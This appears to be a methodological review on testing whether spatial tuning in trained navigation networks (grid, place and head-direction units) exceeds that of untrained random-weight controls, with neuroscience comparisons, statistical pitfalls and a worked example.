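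| Version of the best architecture | Distance from mice, grid scores | Distance from mice, border scores |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 0.122 | 0.188 |
| Trained on place-cell activity | 0.039 | 0.209 |
| Trained on coordinates | 0.518 | 0.438 |

Training on place-cell activity brought the grid scores close enough to those of mice that the difference was no longer statistically significant. It did not improve the match for border scores, and training on coordinates made both matches much worse. In most of the other architectures, the untrained networks matched the mice's grid scores better than the trained ones did. A realistic distribution of grid scores is therefore poor evidence that a network has learned to navigate.

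These distances also give a rough minimum for the number of grid-like units before training. In the two best trained networks, 21–24% of the units in a layer scored above 0.3. If those scores came from the same maps as the distances, at least 17% of the mouse neurons and at least 5% of the untrained units (about 200 of the 4,096 in the layer) must also have scored above 0.3. The threshold is easier to pass here than in Wang, Morris and colleagues' study, because the score uses the average correlation at each set of angles instead of the lowest and highest.

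This is more direct evidence about untrained recurrent networks than filtered noise provides, but these networks received information about position as well as velocity. At the start of each path, a set of weights converted the activity of simulated place cells into the network's initial state, and each path lasted only 20 steps of 20 ms. An untrained network could therefore be tuned to position because its state still carried information about where the path started. Because the simulated place cells had centre-surround fields, some of the untrained maps would then look roughly hexagonal, as in networks that receive such signals as input.

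The researchers also silenced the units with high grid scores in the two best trained networks. Even when they silenced every unit scoring above 0.3, performance fell by at most a few per cent, and silencing the same number of other units had a similar effect. At that threshold, silencing the grid-like units reduced performance slightly more than silencing other units in one network and slightly less in the other.

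## Recordings from animals compared with random-field models

Mainali, Azeredo da Silveira and Burak found that smooth random functions, cut off at a threshold, match recorded place fields in number, size and shape. This match does not show whether experience formed the fields. Random weights do not explain as easily how cells behave together or what happens when familiar cues move or disappear.

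### Place fields in large spaces

Most place cells have a single field in a small enclosure, which leaves little for a statistical model to explain, so recordings from larger spaces are more informative. *How Finite Brains Generalize Without Bound* (2026) reports that bats' place cells in a 200 m tunnel average 4.9 fields in each flight direction, and that only 12% have a single field.

Mainali and colleagues treat each cell as a separate draw from a Gaussian process and set its activity to zero below a threshold. The model has two adjustable numbers: the distance over which the function stays correlated, and the height of the threshold in standard deviations. If the threshold is high, the size s of a field in D dimensions has the distribution

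P(s) = (2β/D) s^(2/D − 1) exp(−β s^(2/D))

where β depends on the two adjustable numbers. The prediction differs between tracks, floors and rooms. Very short fields are rare on a track (D = 1), whereas on a floor (D = 2) the smallest areas are the most common.

For the tunnel, the researchers chose the two numbers to match only the average field length and the average gap between fields. The model's full distributions of lengths and gaps also matched the data. The model fitted the lengths better than a log-normal curve did, even though that curve has one more adjustable number.

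| Animals and space | What the model matched |
|---|---|
| Bats, 200 m tunnel | Field lengths, gaps, peaks per field, steepness at field edges, relation between field length and peak activity |
| Bats, 6 m tunnel | Field shapes, which vary less than in the long tunnel |
| Rats, 48 m track | Field lengths |
| Mice, 40 m virtual track | Field lengths, but only qualitatively |
| Rats, 18.6 m² arena | Field areas, number of fields per cell, lengths of straight slices through fields |
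| Bats, room of 5.8 × 4.6 × 2.7 m | Field volumes, sizes of slices, curvature of field surfaces, relation between volume and peak activity |

The matches in shape are the most convincing, because the researchers had already fixed both of the model's parameters without looking at shapes. They also built a rival model that copied the volumes and peak rates of the bats' fields in the room but was not based on a Gaussian process, and it gave the wrong sizes for slices through the fields. Other experiments have used light to make cells more excitable, which is like lowering the threshold, and new fields appeared, as the Gaussian-process model predicts.

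### Where the model needs adjusting

A single threshold for all cells is too simple. If every cell in the tunnel had the same threshold and its fields were independent, an average of 4.9 fields would leave about 4% of place cells with a single field, but the observed figure was 12%. Mainali and colleagues also found that cells with many fields in one flight direction tended to have many in the other, even though the fields were in different places. Giving the cells a range of thresholds, which could reflect differences in excitability or inhibition, reproduced this correlation.

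*How Finite Brains Generalize Without Bound* reports that field sizes within one cell can differ twentyfold in the bats. By the formula above, if a cell has five independent fields on a track, the largest is typically about four times as long as the smallest, and about one cell in 40 has a twentyfold difference. The model is therefore compatible with a few such cells, but not with a large number.

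The model also needs new parameter values for each environment. Larger environments require a longer correlation distance and a lower threshold, which the model does not explain.

Mainali and colleagues' random-field model assumes that the statistics are the same everywhere in a space. This conflicts with the rat recordings of Tanni and colleagues, in which fields were smaller and more numerous near the walls. A random function could still produce this pattern if its correlation distance were shorter near the walls. The share of cells active at each place would stay the same, because it depends only on the threshold. This would fit Tanni and colleagues' finding that the distribution of activity across the whole population is constant from place to place. Mainali and colleagues acknowledge that their data came from highly familiar, uniform environments and that the assumption may hold only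 in such environments.

Some regularities that seem to contradict randomness may come from the inputs. Lee, Keinath and colleagues (2025) found that CA1 activity changes across altered arenas in a way that is consistent between mice and predicted by models based on the distance and direction of nearby boundaries. Random weights on boundary-tuned inputs could produce this result, though separate random functions for each arena would not. In a wide random layer, the similarity between the population's activity in two situations depends on the inputs and hardly at all on the particular weights, so two animals with different random weights would show the same pattern of similarities.

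### Random-looking fields can be learned and useful

Mainali and colleagues conclude that the connections into CA1 are predominantly random, by which they mean the pattern of connection strengths, however it arose. They suggest it may have built up through many plasticity events, in which signals from the entorhinal cortex trigger changes in the connections from CA3 at random times. *From Morphology to Computation*, by Tasciotti, Iascone and colleagues, describes a common view that place fields result from this kind of plasticity together with the way a neuron's branches combine their inputs. Weights that have never changed could therefore give the same field statistics as weights that plasticity has changed many times.

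Recordings over time are more informative, because a network with fixed weights and stable inputs would have the same fields on the first visit as on the hundredth. *All active hippocampal pyramidal cells are place cells* estimates that every neuron recorded from mouse CA1 is a place cell in familiar environments. In new environments the fraction is lower, and many apparent non-place cells respond to position but have unstable fields. Experience therefore changes something in the brain, though it may stabilise the inputs to CA1 rather than alter the weights there.

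A random-field model can fit place fields well statistically even if the fields have an orderly source. Mulders, Yim and colleagues (2021), in *A structured scaffold underlies activity in the hippocampus*, derive place fields from external cues combined with grid-cell input. They accept that a random process describes the fields well statistically, but aim to predict where individual fields will be.

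Random fields can also encode position. In Hebrew University's *The Brain's Map of Space*, Burak compares the cells' combined activity to "codewords" that identify positions. Suppose 100 cells are each active over a random tenth of a large floor. The probability that one cell responds the same way at two distant places is 0.82, but the probability that all 100 do is about 2 in a billion. Without noise, a decoder could tell almost any two distant places apart, even though no individual cell's map has an orderly pattern.

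### False tuning from slow changes

These comparisons assume that the recorded cells are tuned to position, but an untuned cell can look tuned if its activity changes slowly over time. If a cell happens to be more active for one minute of a session, its rate map will show more activity wherever the animal spent that minute.

An analyst who treats successive moments as independent can find far too many significant correlations. Suppose a neuron's activity and an unrelated behaviour both vary slowly, with correlations that decay exponentially over 10 seconds. A 1,600-second recording divided into 12,000 time bins then provides only as much evidence as about 160 independent samples. A test that assumes 12,000 independent samples would find a significant correlation in about 82% of such pairs, instead of the intended 5%. In 2021, the neuroscientist Guido Meijer demonstrated the problem satirically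 by reporting that 70% of neurons in the mouse brain correlated with cryptocurrency prices, according to The Transmitter.

*Insights in neuronal tuning*, an eLife preprint, compares ways of avoiding this error. The researchers simulated a cell driven only by a slow signal hidden from the analysis, then tested whether each method wrongly attributed the cell's activity to position or either of two other unrelated variables. Cross-validation, which fits a model to part of the data and tests it on the rest, produced false positives in more than 5% of simulations when used alone. Adding a significance test kept the rate at or below 5%, but some versions were strict enough to miss much of the real tuning.

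Adding a cyclical shift test, which works like the wrapped time shifts used for grid scores, gave the best balance. The test moves the behavioural variable by at least 150 bins and refits the model. The researchers repeated this 119 times, left out data near the joins, and corrected for the number of variables tested.

The next check paired the activity of 249 neurons from a mouse's entorhinal cortex in one half of a session with behaviour from the other half, so any apparent tuning had to be false. The cyclical shift test's false-positive rate again stayed within the 5% limit. With the correct pairing, it classified 125 of 147 previously identified grid cells as tuned to position.

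One reviewer warned that cyclical shifts are not always safe. The method assumes that behaviour has the same statistics throughout the session, so a steady trend can make the results misleading. For such data, the researchers suggest a linear shift, which does not join the end of the session to the beginning. They also recommend testing any method on deliberately mismatched recordings.

A missing variable is harder to correct for. If a cell responds to speed and the animal runs faster in one corner, the cell will reliably appear to prefer that corner. Stevenson (2018) found that adding commonly omitted variables changed tuning estimates in motor cortex, hippocampus and visual cortex. A reviewer of the eLife study doubted that any analysis could solve this problem without an experiment that manipulates one of the variables.

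The simplest untrained image network has neither problem, because its units respond only to the image and do not drift slowly. These corrections would therefore leave its position tuning intact.

### Egocentric tuning in place cells

Correlated variables have been a particular problem in studies of egocentric bearing, the direction of a point relative to the way the animal is facing. Suppose a rat spends half its time circling clockwise along the walls and the other half in the interior, facing all directions equally. A place cell is active on a tenth of the path along the walls and nowhere else. The cell is active 8% of the time when the centre of the arena is to the rat's right, and never when the centre is to the left, ahead or behind. The cell responds only to place, but it appears strongly tuned to the bearing of the centre.

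*Heading direction with respect to a reference point modulates place-cell activity* reported significant tuning in 56% of the cells that it classed as modulated by the angle to a reference point. One of its controls randomly shuffled the head directions in time but kept the positions and firing rates. This control would fail in the example above because shuffling breaks the link between direction and position that makes the cell look tuned. The shuffled data would show almost no tuning to the angle, so the original tuning would wrongly look significant.

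Carpenter, Blackstad and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating Egocentric Tuning in Hippocampal CA1 Neurons*, applied established procedures for detecting egocentric tuning to rat recordings and simulated cells. The procedures found tuning in the recordings but also had a high false-positive rate in the simulations. When the researchers used shuffled data that kept the correlation between direction and position, very few hippocampal neurons still appeared tuned. The abstract gives no percentages for either result.

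Other studies use different corrections. *Hippocampal theta sweeps indicate goal direction during navigation* fits each neuron's firing rate at every position together with any egocentric tuning, so place fields do not count as evidence for such tuning. *Home, head direction stability, and grid cell distortion* compares bearings to a real home cage with bearings to the same point when the cage is absent. None of its 342 cells was convincingly tuned to the bearing of home. *Cortical dissociation of spatial reference frames during place navigation* resamples each session so that the animal spends equal time in all 64 squares of the arena. This removes the bias towards favourite places, but the animal may still face different ways in different squares.

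### Head-direction cells that rotate together

A list of tuned units leaves out how the units' responses relate to one another, and these relations allow stricter tests. No one appears to have published a full version of any of the tests below on an untrained network, so the predictions come mainly from how random networks work.

When an experimenter moves a prominent landmark, the preferred directions of head-direction cells usually rotate together. If a 90-degree clockwise move shifts one cell's preferred direction from north to east, it will shift another's from south to west. In a random image network, the southward view may not include the landmark. If one unit's preferred direction shifted from north to east, a unit that preferred south would then still prefer south, and the angle between their preferred directions would shrink from 180 to 90 degrees.

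The test works only if some visible cues stay in place. If the whole scene rotates, the tuning of every unit in a purely visual network rotates with it, whatever the network's weights. An ambiguous room causes a similar problem. *Distinct neural mechanisms for heading retrieval and context recognition in the hippocampus* reports that after animals were disoriented, their place-cell maps mostly matched earlier maps either directly or after a half-turn, in line with the room's geometry. The walls of a rectangular room look the same after a half-turn, so a random network that senses only the walls would make the same error in all its units at once.

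Brain areas also differ in how they respond to conflicting cues. *Cortical dissociation of spatial reference frames during place navigation* reports that postrhinal cells followed local landmarks, while entorhinal and parasubicular cells followed the wider reference frame of the room. A random visual network might therefore be a reasonable baseline for postrhinal cells but a poor one for cells in the other two areas.

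### Relations between cells, and the torus

In a new room, the lattices of two grid cells in the same group may shift and turn, but the offset between them stays the same. Pairs that fire together when the animal is awake also tend to fire together during sleep. *How Finite Brains Generalize Without Bound* cites recordings in which grid cells replay paths in step with place cells during rest.

In a random feedforward network, two units' activity will be correlated in similar ways in two rooms if the same visual features vary together in both, but the correlation will change if the features are unrelated. Random recurrent connections can preserve correlations more reliably. In Breffle and colleagues' simulations, neurons in the same cluster excite one another both on the track and in simulated sleep, without any learning. Preserved joint firing is therefore weak evidence of learning. A fixed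 offset between two lattices is a harder test for random networks, because Breffle and colleagues' place fields were almost uncorrelated between environments.

Random maps alone also fail to explain some of the joint activity of hippocampal cells. *Collective behavior of place and non-place neurons in the hippocampal network* (2016) tested a model in which each cell responds to position independently of the others. The model could not reproduce correlations among larger groups of cells, even with arbitrarily complex and disconnected fields. Thresholded random functions are a special case of this model, so they would also fail unless the cells influenced one another or shared inputs other than position.

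The joint activity of a group of grid cells has the shape of a torus, the surface of a ring doughnut. When the animal moves by one lattice spacing along a lattice direction, every cell in the group returns to its earlier activity, so the group's state depends only on the animal's position within one tile of the lattice. Leaving the tile on one side is the same as entering it on the opposite side, and joining both pairs of opposite sides turns the tile into a torus. Recordings of many grid cells at once show this shape in both awake and sleeping animals.

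A wide random network with smooth, non-repeating inputs should instead map a square arena onto a curved sheet with edges. Selecting only the units with high grid scores would not turn the sheet into a torus, because hexagonal patterns that arise by chance differ in spacing and orientation. But a torus is evidence of learning only if the inputs do not already contain one. If the inputs are grid cells from a single group, every unit's activity repeats when its inputs do, so even random weights preserve the torus. The same happens if a simulated arena has no walls and its opposite edges are joined.

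### Tuning in darkness

Some place cells and head-direction cells keep their tuning in the dark, whereas an image network loses its tuning, whether or not it has been trained. A random network with other smooth inputs, such as smells or contact with the walls, could keep its fields. Experimenters therefore have to remove or scramble these cues before they can attribute tuning in darkness to path integration.

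A random recurrent network could also retain some information from its last input. If this memory decays exponentially with a time constant of 1 second, less than 1% of it remains after 5 seconds. Fields that last for minutes would need another source of information about position.

The untrained version of Pettersen and colleagues' network would be a stronger control, because each unit already keeps its previous activity and adds movement signals to it. Researchers could add visual input from the room to this network, then remove it while velocity input continues. If the network's fields lasted as long as those of real place cells, persistence in darkness would not be evidence of learning either.

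## Choosing the comparison that shows tuning was learned

A reliable test of what training added to a network's spatial tuning needs to compare several trained networks with several untrained ones, and it should treat each network, not each unit, as one observation. Other claims about the same units need other controls.

### Matching the control to the claim

| Claim | Control | Result that would count against the claim |
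|---|---|---|
| A unit's activity depends on position | The unit's own activity, shifted in time | The shifted activity scores as high |
| A unit has a lattice | Filtered noise as smooth as the unit's map | The noise has equally high grid scores |
| The network adds spatial tuning to its inputs | The raw inputs, scored as if they were units | An equal share of the inputs passes |
| Training adds spatial tuning | Untrained networks | As many untrained units pass, with scores as high |
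| The spatial task adds spatial tuning | The same network trained on another task or on scrambled positions | The same tuning appears |
| The network did not copy the pattern from its target | The same task with other readout targets | The pattern appears with only one kind of target |
| The network uses its tuned units | Silencing other units that are similar in activity | Both kinds of silencing do the same damage |

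*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) gives similar advice for research into what neural networks compute. Its title refers to an experiment where a standard brain-imaging analysis found responses to photographs in a dead fish. The paper lists several ways to build a comparison network, or null, such as randomising all the weights, randomising one block of layers, or stopping training early. It warns that "different nulls answer different questions", so researchers should report which one they chose.

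Shuffled activity is the weakest control, especially with a lenient threshold. *Collective behavior of place and non-place neurons in the hippocampal network* counted a neuron as a place cell if its spatial information reached the 80th percentile of the values from time-shifted versions of its activity. Of 78 neurons, 32 passed, but about 16 would have passed even if none had been tuned to position.

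Some shuffles can't test the score. *CANNs* (2026), a software toolkit for studying networks that hold a continuous range of stable states, includes a shuffle that moves the values in each unit's rate map to random bins. This shuffle is meant for studying the joint activity of many units. It would be useless for testing spatial information, because rearranging the values doesn't change the score if the animal spends equal time in every bin.

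*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* shows why an untrained control and the raw inputs are both needed. The researchers gave a small language model the names of places and tried to predict each place's latitude and longitude from the model's activity. The embeddings, the vectors that represent words before the first layer, already explained about 45% of the variation. After the embeddings passed through layers with random weights, the figure fell to about 38%. The trained model's final layers did better than 100 random versions by about 25 standard deviations. Most of the geographical information was therefore available before the first layer, but a researcher who compared the results only with random guessing would have attributed all of it to the layers.

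The random versions in this experiment kept the trained embeddings, so part of their 38% may also come from training. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a review, makes the general point that what a control shows depends on which parts are random and which can still learn. If a researcher randomises a navigation network's recurrent weights but keeps its trained input weights, the comparison shows what the trained recurrent weights add, but not the effect of training as a whole.

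Training can also change spatial tuning in ways that have little to do with space. It may silence some units or make their biases more negative, either of which can make fields more compact. Training the same architecture on another task, such as naming objects in the same pictures, shows how much tuning these general changes produce.

Scrambling the positions gives a closer comparison. Suppose an arena is divided into 400 bins and the network has to output the number of the bin the animal is in. The researcher numbers the bins at random and keeps that numbering throughout training. The network still has to tell every bin apart, but neighbouring bins no longer have related targets. If the same place-like units appear, the layout of the targets did not produce them. Drawing new random numbers at every moment would be a much weaker control, because the network would have nothing to learn about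 individual places.

Changing the readout target, as Schaeffer and colleagues did, tests whether the network copied the target's pattern. The inputs, paths and navigation task should stay the same.

When researchers silence grid-like units to test whether the network uses them, the comparison units should come from the same layers and have similar mean activity, spatial information and output weights.

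One set of comparison units is not enough. *Spectral Probe-Circuits* (2026), a study of language models, removed random sets of components, each with the same number per layer as the set being studied. In one model, the original random set gave a score of 36%, far above the baseline of 4%. Eight further random sets averaged 8% and ranged from below 1% to 28%, which showed that the first result was an outlier.

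### Running the comparison

Before they look at the trained networks' maps, researchers should settle the test, including the bin size, the smoothing, the definition of a field, the ring used for the grid score and the minimum activity. *Choice of method of place cell classification determines the population of cells* found that different methods select different cells, so someone who tries many methods and reports one can easily produce a difference. A few pilot networks, left out of the final comparison, are enough to try out settings.

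The choice of layer also needs a rule. *Controlled Evaluation of EEG Foundation Models* (2026), a study of networks that analyse electrical recordings of brain activity, picks each model's best layer on one set of data and reports that layer's score on another. An analyst who searches every layer of a trained network for the one with the most place-like units must search every untrained network in the same way.

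The next step is to run several seeds of each kind, because untrained networks can differ greatly from one another. *The Tangled Web They Weave* (2026) represents the activity of small networks as geometric structures built from points, links and higher-dimensional pieces. Their size varied strongly across three untrained seeds per architecture. Of the 24 structures from untrained networks, two consisted of unconnected points, and three reached the highest dimension found in the trained networks. A researcher who ran only one seed could have concluded that random weights produce no structure, or that they produce as much as training does.

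In other cases, different seeds give similar results. *Beyond Prediction Accuracy* (2026) compares image networks with brain recordings and finds that untrained networks initialised with four random seeds generally differ less from one another than from the trained networks. The only way to know whether seeds will agree is to run several.

The number of seeds limits what a statistical test can detect. *Controlled Evaluation of EEG Foundation Models* gives every trained model a randomly initialised counterpart and averages over five seeds, but notes that a rank test cannot reach conventional significance with so few. With five paired seeds, even if the trained network scores higher in every pair, the two-sided p-value is 2/32, or about 0.06. With six pairs, it would be about 0.03 if the trained network scored higher in all six.

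If only one trained network exists, a researcher can still compare it with many untrained ones, which cost little to make. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends

p = (1 + k) / (B + 1)

where B is the number of untrained networks and k is how many of them score at least as high as the trained one. With 20 untrained networks, the smallest possible p-value is 1/21, just under 0.05. This test can show that one trained network stands out, but it takes several trained networks to show that training reliably has this effect.

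The best comparison for a trained network is the same network before training, so researchers should save the starting weights. The random seed often determines more than those weights. In the parameter sweep by Wang, Morris and colleagues, it also changed the sensory maps and the animal's path. Comparing each network with its own untrained version holds these other factors constant. *Impact of leaky dynamics on predictive path integration accuracy* (2026) uses a similar design to compare two kinds of recurrent network, giving both the same starting weights in each trial.

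The trained and untrained networks in each pair should then follow the same recorded paths with their weights frozen, and the analyst should bin and smooth their maps identically. Matching the paths takes more care when the network controls the animal. An untrained agent wanders aimlessly, while a trained one may go straight to a goal, so their maps would differ even if their units responded identically to the same inputs. Replaying the trained agent's inputs through the untrained network solves this problem. *The Tangled Web They Weave* does the equivalent, because an untrained network's own outputs would select arbitrary inputs.

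The same problem affects comparisons across training. In *Emergence of Spatial Representation in an Actor-Critic Agent with Hippocampus-Inspired Sequence Generator* (2025), the place fields of a navigating agent gradually stabilised as it learned. The agent's behaviour also changes with learning, so part of the stabilisation could come from more regular paths. Running networks saved during training along the same fixed path would separate changes in the network from changes in the agent's paths.

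Thresholds from animal studies are a poor guide to what training added. *A Survey of Entorhinal Grid Cell Properties* (2018) describes one study that obtained a grid-score threshold of 0.27 from shuffled recordings and another that accepted every cell scoring above zero. A more useful threshold is the score that 95% of untrained units fall below. About 26 of the 512 units in an untrained network would pass it, so a trained network would need clearly more to show that tuning was learned. The threshold should come from a separate batch of untrained networks, so that it is not fitted to either group in the comparison.

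Even with a good threshold, counting the units above it can miss a change, because training could make weakly tuned units untuned and strongly tuned units sharper without changing the count. Plotting the fraction of units above every possible score, with one curve for trained networks and one for untrained networks, would reveal this. To test whether the largest gap between the curves could be due to chance, the researcher can repeatedly relabel whole networks at random as trained or untrained and measure the gap each time. Relabelling individual units would ignore the inputs and connections that units in the same network share.

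The final step is to test the networks in new arenas without updating the weights. Running more seeds in the same room makes the result for that room more precise, but doesn't show whether it holds elsewhere. *Untrained CNNs Exceed Backpropagation in V1 Alignment at High Evaluation Resolution* (2026) found a similar limit when comparing image networks with human brain scans. In a high-level visual area, scores varied little across five seeds, but the choice of pictures created much more uncertainty. *A Negative-Control Protocol for Clinical EEG Foundation-Model Benchmarks* (2026) reports no significance test for one of its comparisons, partly because the same test subjects reappear with every seed.

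If a trained network has more place-like units than its control only in the room where it was trained, it learned something specific to that room. If it also has more in rooms with other shapes and cues, it learned something more general.

### A worked comparison

In an invented example, a researcher trains ten networks of 512 units and finds an average of 120 place-like units per network, with a standard deviation of 30 across networks. Ten untrained networks average 85, with a standard deviation of 25.

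Treating each network as one observation gives

t = (120 − 85) / √(30²/10 + 25²/10) = 35 / 12.3 ≈ 2.8

Training added an estimated 35 place-like units per network (95% confidence interval about 9 to 61, two-sided p about 0.01). This is reasonable evidence of learning, although the untrained networks already had 71% as many place-like units as the trained ones. If a paper reported only the trained networks, readers might credit training with all 120 units.

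Another researcher might pool the units. Each group then has 5,120, of which 1,200 (23.4%) pass in the trained group and 850 (16.6%) in the untrained group. The usual test for two proportions gives

z = (0.234 − 0.166) / √(0.200 × 0.800 × 2/5,120) ≈ 8.6

The p-value is now below one in 10¹⁶. The data are the same, but this test assumes that every unit is an independent observation.

The number of passing units varies too much between networks for units to be passing independently with a fixed probability. If they were, the standard deviation would be about 8 in the untrained group and 10 in the trained group, instead of 25 and 30. The variance is about nine times too large, so each network of 512 units provides as much information as about 55 independent units. An average correlation of only 0.016 between the pass-or-fail results of units in the same network would account for this.

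Pooling units can also exaggerate the uncertainty. Wang, Morris and colleagues' counts of place-like units varied less between seeds than they would have if the units were independent, as a pooled test assumes. Comparing networks is correct whether pooling understates or exaggerates the uncertainty, because it uses the observed spread between networks.

If the untrained networks are the same ten networks before training, a paired test may be more sensitive. Suppose networks that start with many place-like units also tend to finish with many, and the correlation between the two counts is 0.6. The differences then have a standard deviation of 25, which gives a t of 4.4 and a p-value of about 0.002. If the counts were uncorrelated, t would stay at 2.8.

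Smaller experiments would be inconclusive. With five unpaired networks of each kind and the same averages and spreads, t would be 2.0 and the p-value about 0.08. A single trained network with 120 place-like units would be even weaker evidence, since about one in twelve untrained networks would have at least that many if the counts are normally distributed.

### Traps in building an untrained control

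Training usually changes the overall size of the weights as well as their pattern. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) tested language models with their weights from before training, and with new random weights that had the same mean and variance as each trained weight matrix. On some measures, especially in larger models, the new weights gave results closer to the trained model's than the starting weights did. Heap and colleagues suspect that the size of the weights is the reason.

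The size of the random weights matters particularly in recurrent networks, because it affects how long past input influences their activity. Suppose activity halves at each 50 ms step. Less than 1% of it remains after 0.35 seconds, so the network responds almost entirely to recent input. With larger weights, activity might fall by only 5% per step and take 4.5 seconds to drop below 1%. The two networks' maps could look quite different even though both have random weights.

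Comparing a trained network with its starting weights measures the effect of everything that training changed, including the size of the weights. Comparing it with random weights of matched size tests whether the learned pattern of connections matters beyond that. If trained networks have more place-like units than networks with the starting weights, but no more than networks with size-matched random weights, training produced the increase by changing the size of the weights. The size-matched control can also keep the trained biases.

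Another pitfall is giving a recurrent network the starting location of each path. Wang, Morris and colleagues note that earlier models trained on segments of about one or two seconds, after which the simulated animal moved to a new location. They say one of these models used a small additional network to set the hidden state after each move, while another reset it to zero. They instead carried the hidden state over from one segment to the next.

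If the initial state depends on the starting position, as in Nayebi and colleagues' networks, an untrained network can have fields without tracking any movement. An animal moving at 40 cm per second ends a one-second segment at most 40 cm from where it started, less than a fifth of the side of a 2.2 m arena, so its starting position still predicts its current position well. Researchers can test for this effect by running one long path and discarding the beginning, or by giving the network the wrong starting position and checking whether its fields move. They should run the same test on the trained network, since it may rely on the same information.

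Counts can also mislead if the networks have different numbers of active units. In the network trained by Wang, Di Tullio and colleagues, about 80% of active units passed the test, but only 8% of all units did, which may be no higher than the share before training. Readers therefore need to know how many units each network has, how many are active and how many pass.

The definition of "active" can also create a difference. Wang, Morris and colleagues require a mean rate above 0.1 Hz. In an artificial network, the scale of activity is partly arbitrary, and doubling it can move units above the cutoff without changing their tuning. Setting the cutoff relative to the network's average activity avoids this, as does checking whether the result holds at a much lower cutoff.

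Figures often show only the best units, which look impressive partly because they were picked from many. If scores follow a bell curve, the best of 512 units is typically about 3.0 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of 4,096 is about 3.6. A larger network will therefore seem to have better-tuned units even if its scores have the same distribution as a smaller network's. A fair figure shows the best units from trained and untrained networks of the same size, alongside a random selection from each.

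### Tuning that was useful from the start

Random features can be useful, even though subtracting the untrained count from the trained one can suggest that the tuning present before training is unimportant. In *Untrained CNNs Exceed Backpropagation in V1 Alignment at High Evaluation Resolution*, the untrained network matched human brain activity better than the trained ones in the first two visual areas, but had the lowest scores in two later areas. *Randomly connected networks generate emergent selectivity and predict decoding properties* (2019) reports that a random network reproduced many features of recordings from the mouse parietal cortex, and suggests that such selectivity could be an important principle in some brain areas.

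This objection means that the network may depend on its place-like units, not that it learned them. Training only the output weights would test how well random tuning can support the task, provided that each network gets a suitable learning rate. *Controlled Evaluation of EEG Foundation Models* found that using the same rate for the pretrained and random models under-trains the random one, which exaggerates the value of pretraining.

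Finding no difference in tuning doesn't prove that training did nothing, either. *Interpreting GFlowNets for Drug Discovery* (2025) tested a network that designs molecules. A linear decoder scored 0.586 when estimating a molecule's drug-likeness from the trained network and 0.581 from an untrained one. Only the trained network could generate useful molecules, so the researchers concluded that the decoder didn't detect what the network had learned. Similarly, a navigation network could learn to track position while its number of place-like units stayed constant.

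Training might select units that are already place-like. If 85 units are place-like at the start, training could strengthen their connections to the output and weaken those of other units, without changing any unit's map. The place-like count would remain 85, but the network would depend on those units far more. To test for this, researchers can check whether units with higher spatial information at the start have larger output weights at the end, then silence those units to see whether task performance drops.

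Training could also sharpen fields that already exist. An on-off unit whose field shrinks from a quarter of the arena to a sixteenth goes from 2 bits of spatial information to 4. Both values exceed a threshold of 0.2 bits, so counting the units above that threshold would not reveal the change. *REMI* (2025) shows examples of place fields that became more specific from the second to the twentieth to the fiftieth round of training. These are consistent with sharpening, but even the earliest comes from a partly trained network.

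Researchers have to follow the same units through training to distinguish sharpening from replacement. Wang, Morris and colleagues charted the number of units of each type over time, but these counts cannot show whether the same units kept their fields. In the invented example, the network has 85 place-like units before training and 120 after. If the two groups were unrelated, they would share about 20 units by chance.

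| Place-like both before and after | Lost | Gained | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 5 | 40 | Training kept most of the original units and added others |
| 20 | 65 | 100 | Training replaced most of the original units |

Both rows have the same net increase of 35. Even in the first row, the units' fields might have moved during training, so the researcher should also compare each unit's map before and after. If the two maps are much more alike than maps from randomly paired units, the units kept their original fields. Using the full scores as well as the pass-or-fail results prevents small changes near the threshold from being mistaken for gains and losses.

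The researcher needs to save the network often, especially early in training. *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training* (2023) tracked how strongly units in an image-recognition network preferred particular kinds of object. This selectivity rose sharply during the first pass through the training images, then fell quickly in the earlier layers. Comparing only the network before and after training would have missed most of the rise and fall. A network saved after the first pass would also have been a poor substitute for an untrained control.

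A unit's original tuning may survive training even if it was not useful. In a wide network, each weight may change so little during training that most units keep their tuning whatever the task. Training the same starting network on a task unrelated to space provides a comparison. If its place-like units keep their tuning just as often, the spatial task is not the reason the tuning survived.

An intervention before training would be more conclusive. In one copy of the network, the researcher replaces the input weights of the units that start out place-like with new random weights, chosen so that those units are no longer place-like. In a second copy, the researcher replaces the input weights of an equal number of other units, whose tuning stays about as weak as before. Both copies are then trained as usual. If the first copy learns more slowly than the second or ends with larger position errors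 across several seeds, the tuning present at the start helped the network learn. If both copies do equally well, the network can learn the task without that initial tuning.
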